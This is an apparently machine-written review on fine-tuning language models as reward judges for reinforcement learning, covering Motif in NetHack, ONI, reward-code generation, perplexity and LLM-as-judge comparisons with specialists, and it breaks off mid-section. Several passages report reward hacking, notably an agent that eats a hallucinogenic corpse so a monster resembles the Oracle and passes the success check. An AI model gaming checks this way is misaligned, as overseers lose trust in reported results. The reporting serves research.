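# Fine-tuning language models to judge progress in domains missing from their pretraining data

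## How a language model supplies a reward, and what it means for a domain to be missing from its training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward later. What it adjusts is its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation. A game-playing program might earn a point for every monster it kills, and a simulated robot arm might earn one only when a drawer stands open. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

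$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

The environment determines the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, but somebody has to write the reward, and that is much of the difficulty. If the program is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it may never get there by acting at random at the start of training, and so never learn. A designer can add rewards for steps along the way, but the program will maximise those rewards exactly as written, sometimes through behaviour that doesn't help it reach the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking.

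A language model can also supply a reward, using what it learned in training. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over terabytes of text, and as it improves it learns much of what the text is about. Vision-language models also take in images. After pretraining, fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the model's weights. Prompting gives the model text without changing its weights. A pretrained model has usually processed guides to games it has never played, so it can often tell that a door opening is a better sign than a bump into a wall, and a program can turn that judgment into a reward.

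*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as the judge that supplies the reward in the dungeon game NetHack. The judge, Llama 2, already had knowledge of the game. Another model the paper tested, FLAN-T5 XXL, misidentified NetHack as a first-person shooter. The paper left it to future work to fine-tune models for domains they have no knowledge of. Whether that can succeed depends on how the judge's knowledge affects the reward and on what exactly is missing.

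### Four ways to get a reward from a model

The simplest way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it for a score. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a description of what the learning program had just done, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. A small parser turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. In one of their tasks, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or refuses. The objective might be to refuse any offer below 30 per cent, which they conveyed to GPT-3 with ten labelled examples or one example with an explanation. Kwon and colleagues list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation. This matters for long tasks, because a program that has nearly succeeded gets the same 0 as one that has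 not started. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) instead asked for a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress.

In AI feedback, the judge compares two situations instead of scoring one. It picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal, or neither. Researchers collect many of these preferences and fit a separate reward model to them, which then scores situations one at a time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that this is more complex than asking for a score directly, and reports early results in which simpler uses of the model's answers did surprisingly well. Still, when Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues used unadapted models to compare all four methods, only AI feedback gave usable rewards in every domain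 they tried.

A model can also write the reward as a program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the model receives a plain-language description of the environment and returns a Python function that computes a reward from the observation, the action and a few other quantities. The researchers check the function in a sandbox. In one mode, they also run short training trials, diagnose what went wrong and send the diagnosis back to the model, for up to three rounds of revision. An earlier system, Eureka, gave the model the environment's source code, sampled several candidate functions, trained a policy on each and asked the model to improve the best one. In *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe Eureka's results as on a par with human reward design. They also note that the code relies on common sense from pretraining,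 which is limited for specialised tasks that the training data did not cover.

The last method asks the model for no words at all. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a sentence or an image, arranged so that things with similar meanings get similar lists. One network embeds the current observation $o$ as $f(o)$, another embeds a sentence $l$ describing the goal as $g(l)$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

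$$r(o)=\frac{f(o)\cdot g(l)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert g(l)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cao and colleagues describe a variant built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It compares the observation with the intended goal and with a set of alternative goals, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 only when the intended goal's probability exceeds a threshold. A cosine can be computed for any picture, so the network returns an ordinary-looking number even if it was trained on nothing like the observation.

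The methods also differ in what they need from the domain. *CoRe* (2026) compares systems that write reward code, which need the environment's code and a task description, with systems that give scores or preferences, which need the task description and images of what the agent sees. A domain without simulator code that can be read therefore favours scores or preferences. Yu and colleagues list some reward systems that use a model off the shelf and others that first fine-tune it on data from the domain. The earliest fine-tuned system they list is from 2022.

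### Motif, step by step

Later work on AI feedback for games and robots keeps returning to Motif's design. NetHack draws its dungeon with text characters and generates new levels for every game. It also prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of screens, and Motif treats these messages as captions of the situation.

To collect situations to compare, the researchers trained an existing reinforcement learning program to maximise the game score. They did ten separate runs of a billion steps each and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps. This gave them about ten million observations from play of widely varying skill, with no record of actions or rewards. They drew 500,000 pairs from these observations.

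The researchers gave Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) the two messages in each pair and prompted it to describe what it knew about NetHack and the game's goal, analyse both messages, and then name the better one or neither. A program searched the answer for the choice. If it found none, the researchers prompted the model once more, and they dropped the pair if that also failed. Pairs of identical messages were automatically labelled "neither". The option to answer "neither" keeps some guesses out of the data, and it is the only part of the procedure that could reveal a judge's ignorance.

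The stored label records only the judge's choice, without its reasoning. In one published example, Llama 2 compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message, partly because it reasoned that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon. That reason was wrong, since a staircase up leads the other way, but the choice was still defensible.

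Next comes the reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that gives each message a score. Motif fits it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one situation wins:

$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}=\sigma\big(r_\phi(o_1)-r_\phi(o_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*CodeScaler* (2026), which trains a reward model for computer code, uses the second form. If the network scores one message 1.2 and another 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the first message a probability of about 0.73 of being preferred.

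Training adjusts the network to make the judge's labels more probable by reducing a loss. For each pair, the loss is $-\ln P(o_1\succ o_2)$ if the judge chose the first message, $-\ln P(o_2\succ o_1)$ if it chose the second, and the average of the two if it chose neither. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the higher-scored message, 1.31 if it chose the other, and 0.81 if it refused to choose. The loss for a refusal is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so refusals pull scores together. Chatbot developers use the same two steps with human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model and then using reinforcement learning against it.

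Researchers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model, which gives the reward model an understanding of meaning, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains. Motif instead used a small network that reads the message letter by letter, so anything it learned about NetHack had to come from the labels. Final performance dropped only slightly when the number of labeled pairs was cut to around 100,000, but it collapsed with a few tens of thousands.

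Only differences between scores enter the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, so the preferences say nothing about where zero lies, and a policy that collects rewards step by step needs to know. Motif settles this by hand. It subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases} r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

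to each message $m$. The threshold $\epsilon$ sits at the median of the scores, so the lower half earns nothing. This removes noise from the judge's weaker comparisons, and it also removes information. The lowest-scoring messages included several about kicking or hitting the player's pet, and after thresholding they cost the policy nothing.

$N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and the exponent $\beta$ is 3. A message worth 0.8 on its first appearance earns $0.8/2^3=0.1$ on its second and about 0.03 on its third, and its total for the game stays below 0.97 however often it recurs. The count was essential, because with $\beta$ at 0 the agents fell into endless loops. The judge favoured interacting with objects such as armour and weapons, which the actions available in that task did not let the agents use.

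Finally the researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the weighted sum

$$r_{\text{effective}}=\alpha_1 r_{\text{int}}+\alpha_2 r$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward. Setting $\alpha_2$ to zero leaves the judge as the only source of reward, and agents trained this way reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. (On another task, with both rewards combined, the agent satisfied the success check without reaching the goal, a case that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells.) The policy took in the message, the character's statistics and a cropped view of the screen, though the reward model read only the message. Nobody consulted Llama 2 again once the labels were in, and the reward model stayed fixed while the policy moved on to situations that the original players may never have reached.

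### Four kinds of gap

"A domain the model does not know" can describe quite different situations.

A model's training data may cover a domain well, but under different rules from the version it has to judge. Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each combination of choices has a payoff for each player. They asked which outcomes met a standard, such as equal payoffs or the largest total. Compared with a prompt that left the standard out, stating it raised accuracy by 48 per cent on average when the payoffs were matched to their usual choices, but by 36 per cent when they were shuffled, even though the prompt listed every payoff in both cases. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the usual versions. If so, what GPT-3 had learned about those versions interfered with its answers about the shuffled ones. Reversed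 Wordle, in which Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours, is a similar case. Motif's looping agent is another, because picking up better armour is good advice in NetHack but not in a version with no action for wearing it.

**Familiar concepts in unfamiliar observations.** MetaWorld is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, one of which is to sweep an object into a hole. A vision-language model's training will have included many examples of sweeping and holes, but it may have included very few rendered images of this arm and table. The model lacks the link between these images and the words, and captioned images are the obvious data to train it on. If a stronger model writes the captions, it must be able to interpret the images itself.

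A judge that is **missing facts** about a domain can read every word and still be unable to tell what counts as progress. A model trained on English text but not on NetHack would understand a message about a staircase leading down, but would have no reason to think that down is the right direction. The facts have to come from a manual, an expert, a teacher model that has them, or experience in the domain. More screenshots will not help unless someone writes the facts beside them.

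**Missing vocabulary or kind of input.** A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list, and it can take in only the types of data it was built for. Motif needed captions because Llama 2 was a text model. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues had the same problem with outputs when they trained the vision-language model PaliGemma to control the robot arm directly. Its vocabulary had no tokens for arm movements, so they replaced its least frequent tokens with codes for them. To handle raw vibration readings, for example, a model would need either a tool that translates them into text or pictures, or new inputs and enough training to interpret them.

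Most real domains will combine these gaps. This matters when interpreting experiments, because a fine-tuning method that closes one gap offers little evidence about the others. For example, a model has much less to learn when a few rules have been corrected than when the whole field is new.

### Knowledge that is there but unused, and goals that nobody stated

A judge can also fail in a domain it knows well if it isn't prompted to use what it knows. Getting a model to do so is called elicitation, and Motif does some of this by having the model summarise NetHack before making the comparison. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. The bare version left the model to work out the aim of the game, while the other added a one-sentence instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The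 bare prompt already gave good results, and the added sentence improved them considerably.

The sentence may have raised the score by prompting the model to use knowledge it already had, by supplying knowledge it lacked, or by correcting the model's goal, if it had been judging by some other reasonable standard such as staying alive. Only the second fills a gap in knowledge, and it is hard to tell which of these happened.

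*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a case where the language model's only problem was not knowing the goal. The researchers applied Motif to an agent that sets its own goals, so the model had to compare two stretches of behaviour without being told what the agent was trying to do. This need not matter in a survival game such as Crafter, where losing health is bad and gaining resources is good under almost any goal. In the simpler world of this experiment, turning left, picking something up and doing nothing could each be right, depending on the goal. In one recorded answer, the model assumed that the agent had to walk to an object and marked it down for trying to pick the object up, an error that more knowledge about that world would not have fixed.

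The same confusion arises in fine-tuning, and its severity depends on the type of training data. Preference labels convey a goal. If the deeper dungeon level wins in every training pair, the model can learn to favour depth without learning any facts about dungeons. Captions that only describe a scene convey much less about the goal. A gain after fine-tuning can therefore come from new knowledge, better use of old knowledge, or a goal learned from the labels. A fair control is to put the goal and the same information into the unadapted model's prompt and measure how much of the gain this recovers.

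### Why absence is hard to prove

Ideally, a researcher would show that knowledge was missing from a model before claiming that fine-tuning supplied it. Developers seldom publish their training text, even for many models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 2, so outsiders can't search it. Searching a public corpus wouldn't settle the question either, because a search for a game's name would miss descriptions that never use the name, and a model might work out much of an unmentioned game from similar ones. Testing the model runs into the elicitation problem, since a model that gives a wrong answer may give the right one when prompted differently.

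Researchers use three substitutes. The first is to invent a rule, as in reversed Wordle. This is about the safest way to ensure that something is missing from a model's training data, but only the rule itself is missing. The letters, the guessing and the idea of colour clues all still appear in the training data, so the test covers a narrow gap. The description of reversed Wordle has also been public since October 2024, so a model trained later may have been trained on it.

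Researchers can use material from after the training cut-off, the date at which the model's training data ends. This gives larger and more natural test domains, but it depends on the developer reporting the date accurately, including for any data added in later rounds of training. New material also tends to resemble old material; a game released after the cut-off, for example, may be a sequel.

Or they can measure how surprising the model finds text about the domain. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

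$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues report perplexity for two of their domains. PaliGemma scored 16.03 on captions of the robot-sweeping images. The researchers took this score, together with poor results on the task, as a sign that the model needed adapting. Their language model scored 6.97 on a description of the reversed Wordle rules, against 5.06 for the standard rules. They considered that difference small enough to try hints in the prompt before any fine-tuning. But the judge's preferences under the reversed rules were very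 poor, so a modest rise in perplexity can accompany a serious failure of judgement.

Perplexity depends on wording as well as content, so a false statement in common phrasing can have lower perplexity than a well-known fact in odd phrasing. The two sets of Wordle rules presumably share most of their words, but the few that differ determine which guess is better. The robot and Wordle figures can't be compared with each other because they come from different models and different kinds of text, and no perplexity value marks the point where a domain becomes unknown. Perplexity works best for comparing two texts of the same style within one model. Even then, testing the judge's actual preferences is a better guide to whether its rewards will be good.

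## What models judge correctly before any adaptation

A judge needs fine-tuning only where it makes mistakes without it, so this section starts with unadapted models. In games, researchers can train a policy on the judge's rewards and measure how well the policy plays. In fields such as dietetics and law, they can compare the judge's verdicts with those of specialists on the same material. Both kinds of result are easy to misread, because a model may fail due to the wording of the prompt or succeed through common sense that has little to do with the domain.

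### Knowing NetHack and judging NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues checked candidate judges for Motif by asking them to describe NetHack and the player's goal. Llama 2 70B described the randomly generated dungeon, permanent death and the Amulet of Yendor, which the player has to fetch from the lowest level. FLAN-T5 XXL described the game in one line as a first-person shooter. These answers were a sensible reason to choose Llama 2, but they are weak evidence of how well either model judges progress. The paper reports no policy trained on FLAN-T5's preferences, so nobody knows how bad its rewards would have been. A model that misdescribes NetHack as a shooter might still rank "You kill the newt!" above "You collapse under your load," because the words alone suggest which is better.

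Conversely, Llama 2 passed this quiz but still misread messages. In one published example, it compared an empty message with "It's solid stone," which appears when the player bumps into a wall. Llama 2 thought the second message meant that the player was standing on a stone floor, but it still gave the correct label, that neither message was better.

Training a separate policy with each of several judges gives better evidence. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues did this with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, on a task that rewards the agent only when it reaches the third level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never got there. Adding a reward based on the judge's labels led to some success, and larger judges produced higher success rates. The researchers had expected this if larger models have more domain knowledge or more common sense, but the experiment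 can't separate the two. Larger models are also generally better at following a long prompt and at comparing two things step by step, and either ability could have improved the labels without any extra knowledge of NetHack.

Their prompt comparison holds the model fixed and varies the information it is given. A bare prompt worked well, and adding one sentence of hints made it work considerably better. They also tried three other sentences, each of which stated a goal without explaining how NetHack works. The results suggest how much of such a gain can come from stating a goal. Compared with the bare prompt, telling the judge to favour gold produced an agent that collected 106 per cent more of it, telling it to favour combat led to 150 per cent more kills, and telling it to favour descending led to 17 per cent more descents.

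Even a change of wording can affect the result. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues reworded their prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. The game score hardly changed, but the agent behaved differently when its task was to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With the original prompt, it learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and wait until another monster looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the success check. With the reworded prompt, it learned to go down the dungeon and find the Oracle. The judge's knowledge was the same in both runs, so a poor result from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

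### When a larger judge made no difference

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, by contrast, found no significant difference between judges of different sizes. They reran the original Motif with Llama 3.1 at 8 and at 70 billion parameters on two tasks, maximising the game score and finding the Oracle, with five runs for each. They then used the 8-billion model in their own system, ONI, which trains the policy and the reward at the same time, with the judge labelling messages from the agent's own play.

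The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks and different generations of model. Llama 3.1 8B may already contain enough information about the early game for these tasks, in which case adding parameters would not help. ONI did not test either model for this information, so this explanation is a guess.

There is better evidence that the tasks need little knowledge. One of ONI's comparison methods uses no language model. It rewards a message by the cosine similarity between its summed word vectors and those of a sentence describing the goal. The goal sentence mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, so messages with similar words score well. This method performed similarly to Motif and ONI on the same tasks. If matching words is enough for most of that performance, experiments on these tasks can't easily show that one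 language model understands NetHack better than another.

(The word matching did need Motif's rule of paying less for repeated messages. Without it, the method failed on all three tasks where Zheng and colleagues tried removing it. Part of what looks like good judgement in these experiments comes from this rule.)

Results from the simplest version of ONI support the same conclusion. This version has the judge label each message as helpful or not, stores the labels in a lookup table, and gives no reward for a message that isn't in the table. It did surprisingly well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the early game, where messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur often. Running the judge on four graphics processors instead of one produced far more labels but no significant change in performance. A version that learned a classifier from the labels did about as well when trained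 on only 1% of them.

The comparison could also hide a real difference between the models in other ways. Motif's standard prompt includes the hints about monsters, gold and stairs, which give the smaller model some knowledge that the larger one might already have had. An agent can pass the Oracle task by hallucinating, so success there doesn't closely reflect the quality of the judge's advice. With five runs per model, a moderate difference could also go unnoticed.

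Word matching failed when the goal became more complicated. Zheng and colleagues tested it on two opposed goals, to collect gold but never kill monsters and to kill monsters but never collect gold. It produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because both goals mention gold and monsters. The language model distinguished the goals, and its agents behaved accordingly. The model's understanding of "but never" is knowledge of English, so it would carry over to a game missing from the pretraining data.

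On tasks like these, domain knowledge most likely helps only until the judge can recognise the common signs of progress. Anyone testing fine-tuning in an unfamiliar domain could first try word matching as a quick check. If word matching performs nearly as well as the unadapted judge, the task is probably too easy to show whether new knowledge improves the rewards.

### Ranking situations without predicting them

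It is more demanding to test whether a model knows a domain's dynamics, or how the domain changes from one moment to the next. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues wanted to know why language models did badly when asked to choose actions directly, and suspected that the models did not understand what actions do. In one test, they gave a model the current observation and an action, and asked it to pick the true next observation over a random one. In a second test, they gave it the current and next observations and asked which of two actions had led from one to the other. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. They describe the results on both as relatively poor, a sign of limited understanding of the actions and their effects.

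They also asked the models to predict the next observation directly. Accuracy was 65 per cent on MiniWob-Hard, a set of small web-page tasks such as ticking boxes and playing noughts and crosses. Accuracy was 28 per cent on Wordle and 0 per cent on NetHack. They left out MetaWorld because the models can't generate images.

These last figures understate what the model knows, because a low score can reflect the unpredictability of the game as well as the model's ignorance. In MiniWob-Hard, the page shows everything relevant and the same click always has the same effect. In NetHack, however, the next screen can depend on chance and on parts of the dungeon that the player hasn't seen, so even an expert human would rarely predict it exactly. In Wordle, the colours that follow a guess depend on the hidden word. The two-choice tests are fairer, because a player who understands the game can often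 reject a random alternative without knowing exactly what comes next.

Yet rewards from language models worked in the same games, because a judge only has to order situations correctly, which takes much less knowledge than predicting what happens next. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ of a state $s$ is the discounted total reward $J(\pi)$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect, counted from $s$ onwards. To choose well between situations $s_1$ and $s_2$, a judge needs only the sign of $V^{\pi}(s_1)-V^{\pi}(s_2)$. For example, three green letters in Wordle are better than none whatever the next guess reveals, and a staircase down is better than a blank wall even if the player has no idea what the next level looks like.

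Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested this by comparing the reward model with the values of policies at different stages of training. The correlation grew as the policies got better, and it was higher than the correlation with the environment's own reward. For Wordle, they programmed a near-optimal policy and estimated its values by playing games out. The reward model correlated almost perfectly with those values. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the rewards went up when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on these rewards learned in a fraction of the time it took with a reward only at the goal.

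The comparison is limited because GPT-4o chose the actions in these experiments and Llama 3 judged the text, but the paper does not name the model that took the dynamics tests. The Wordle prompt also explained what black, yellow and green mean, so the near-perfect result shows a model applying rules from its prompt as much as recalling them. Still, that result makes the failure on reversed Wordle more informative, because changing only the colour code made the unadapted judge's preferences very poor. The judge could still use common sense about word games, but this couldn't make up for misreading the colours.

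### How far judging is easier than producing

Motif relies on an older idea that evaluating something is often easier than generating it. The game results seem to support this. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues had GPT-4o act directly, with worked examples in the prompt and rounds of self-criticism. They compared it with policies trained on preferences from smaller, openly available models, which were prompted only to reason step by step. GPT-4o did as well as these policies on MiniWob-Hard and worse elsewhere.

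This comparison doesn't quite isolate judging from producing, because the judge was paired with a reinforcement learning algorithm that learned through very long practice which actions led to the rewarded situations. GPT-4o had to produce good actions with no practice. The result therefore supports a weaker but still useful claim, that a judge combined with a lot of practice can beat a better model without any.

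Writing reward code is a closer comparison, because a learning algorithm does the practising in both cases. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues had GPT-4o write the code for image observations, performance was 0 per cent without an expert demonstration and 79 per cent with one. When Llama 3 70B wrote code for readings of the robot's own position, performance rose from 0 to 10 per cent after the researchers supplied background knowledge about the environment. Comparing images required neither kind of help, although it didn't work well on every task.

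In all these cases, what makes one situation better than another is visible in the situation itself. A judge can recognise an open door or a green letter even if it couldn't have planned how to get there. But to notice a false statement in a paragraph of dietary advice, the judge needs the same fact it would have needed to write the paragraph correctly, so the advantage of judging over producing shrinks or disappears. Many of the domains where someone might want to fine-tune a judge are like dietary advice in this respect.

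### Judges beside specialists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of advice in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer in their own field, and GPT-4 chose between the same pairs of answers.

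GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 per cent of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60 and 72 per cent. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50 per cent agreement, so GPT-4 was roughly halfway between chance and the specialists' agreement with one another.

The specialists' comments suggest what GPT-4 missed. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and instead credited answers for following the instruction or giving more detail. (Motif's judge also tended to favour longer messages.) But GPT-4 gave its reasons only after choosing, so they may not be what decided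 its choice.

The detailed results don't fit very well with the idea that GPT-4 lacked the specialists' knowledge. The researchers also asked which answer was better on particular points, such as accuracy and clarity. A shortage of facts should have lowered agreement on accuracy most in both fields. In mental health, GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on accuracy 80 per cent of the time, more than on any other point. In dietetics it agreed on accuracy 56 per cent of the time, about the same as on clarity or personalisation. There were only about ten questions for each point in each field, so these figures are weak evidence.

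The researchers then told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist, an instruction that adds no facts. Overall agreement rose by four percentage points in both fields. They also had lay people make the same choices, and the lay people agreed significantly more with the ordinary GPT-4 than with the version playing an expert. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model had absorbed the preferences of the non-specialists who rated its answers in training. If they are right, part of the gap comes from the standard GPT-4 applied by default, and fine-tuning on specialists' labels could raise agreement by changing that standard without adding knowledge.

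In law, the rules also differ from country to country. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that general-purpose models often miss these differences without detailed context. The exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, is a hard test of such country-specific knowledge. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, both with and without a system that looked up legal texts.

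The models reached satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part. Both the official committee and language models marked the written judgments, and the models' marks often diverged from the committee's. Karp and colleagues describe the usual form of this method, in which the judging model compares each answer with a reference answer. That should remove much of the need to know the law, but the judging model still has to decide whether a differently argued judgment is legally sound, because a reference can't cover every argument. Satisfactory scores on factual questions therefore don't guarantee that a model can grade an argument that uses the same facts. A quiz alone is not enough to screen judges for a specialist field, though it was more or less adequate for NetHack.

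GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are old models, and their exact scores matter less than how these tests can mislead. For example, an average can hide poor performance in part of a domain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists knowledge bias, sensitivity to the prompt and sensitivity to answer order among the systematic errors of judges, and allows error rates to differ across parts of the material. Suppose a judge labels 90 per cent of pairs correctly in the four-fifths of a domain that resembles its training data, and guesses in the remaining fifth. Its overall accuracy is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=0.82$, which looks usable. Only separate labels for the unfamiliar fifth would show that the judge is guessing there.

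## Fine-tuning and prompting tested in the same simulated tasks

Developers can fix a judge that guesses in part of a domain by fine-tuning it or by putting the missing information in its prompt. In 2024, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues fine-tuned one judge for a robot task and gave another hints in its prompt for a word game. They also had models write reward code for the robot, with and without extra knowledge in the prompt. This is still the most direct test of these two methods, although they never tried both on the same judge and task.

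### About a hundred captions

In the robot task, MetaWorld's sweep-into, a simulated arm has to sweep a green puck into a square hole in the table, and the attempt succeeds if the puck stays in the hole (*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025). The judge was PaliGemma, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues showed it two images from the simulation, asked whether each one satisfied the task, and turned the answers into a preference between them. A policy trained on the resulting rewards succeeded in only 15 per cent of attempts.

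Because of this result and PaliGemma's perplexity of 16.03 on captions of the images, the researchers fine-tuned the judge. They used GPT-4o, a stronger model, as a teacher model to caption images of the task, then trained PaliGemma to produce each caption from its image. They report significant gains in the policy's success after a few epochs (passes through the training data), with as few as about 100 image-caption pairs.

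They plot these gains without stating a number, but another result in the paper narrows things down a little. PaliGemma's preferences led to 72 per cent success on MetaWorld, where the study used three tasks: sweep-into, opening a drawer and kicking a ball into a goal. If 72 per cent is a plain average and sweep-into stood at 15 per cent, the other two tasks would have to average

$$\frac{3\times72-15}{2}=100.5$$

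per cent, which is impossible. So the 72 per cent most likely comes from the fine-tuned judge. (A separate comparison with human-designed rewards states outright that its MetaWorld result does.) Unfortunately this says little about the size of the improvement, because any success rate on sweep-into from 16 per cent upwards would fit the average.

Fine-tuning can also destroy a model's earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A judge that could no longer identify holes and pucks would be useless, even if it had learned many captions. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues therefore tested PaliGemma on four public benchmarks during training. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture, GQA contains questions about real-world scenes, AI2D contains questions about diagrams, and MMMU contains problems from many academic subjects. Overall performance fell only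 marginally, and the AI2D score rose.

For comparison, they fine-tuned PaliGemma to control the arm by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. Whenever this significantly improved success, it also caused catastrophic forgetting of everything the model had known. They acknowledge that cloning can still be the better choice for someone who only cares how well the arm performs.

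The two kinds of training differed in several ways. Cloning taught PaliGemma to output codes for arm movements, whereas the captions were ordinary English, much closer to what it already produced. Cloning also needed data from an expert that could already do the task. The result is decent evidence that training on text preserves a model's general abilities better than training on actions, but weaker evidence that learning to judge preserves them better than learning to act, because PaliGemma never trained on judgements.

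### What the captions could have taught

The judge improved, but the experiment does not show why. PaliGemma may have learned new facts, become better at recognising what was in the images, or become better at using what it already recognised.

New facts are the least likely explanation. Judging progress in sweep-into takes common sense, since the puck should get closer to the hole and the task has no hidden rules. New facts are also unlikely to explain the rise on AI2D, because captions of a robot's table contain no information about diagrams. If that rise was more than noise, the training changed something general, such as how readily PaliGemma connects a picture with a description.

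Better perception would explain the result well, since captions could teach PaliGemma which green shape is the puck and which square is the hole. The training data also contained no preferences, so PaliGemma can't simply have copied a goal from labels. But captioning overlaps with judging in this task, because a caption that describes the puck as inside the hole nearly settles whether the image satisfies the task.

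It is also possible for a judge to improve when nobody tells it anything about the scene. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, adapted judges that score an image by its cosine similarity to a description of the goal. Their fine-tuning uses no labels. It penalises the judge for being inconsistent. In CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a cart, a pole leaning 15 degrees left deserves the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees right, so mirroring the image shouldn't change the score. Turning the image upside down should change it. For one of their two methods the loss is

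$$L=\beta\,\mathrm{std}(r,r^{+})-(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{std}(r,r^{-})$$

where $r$ is the score of the original image, $r^{+}$ stands for the scores of equivalent images, $r^{-}$ for the scores of images that should differ, and std is the standard deviation. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose the judge gives 0.30 to an image, 0.20 to its mirror image and 0.28 to the upside-down version. The two standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.01, and the loss is 0.02. Training lowers the loss by pulling the mirror images together and pushing the upside-down one away.

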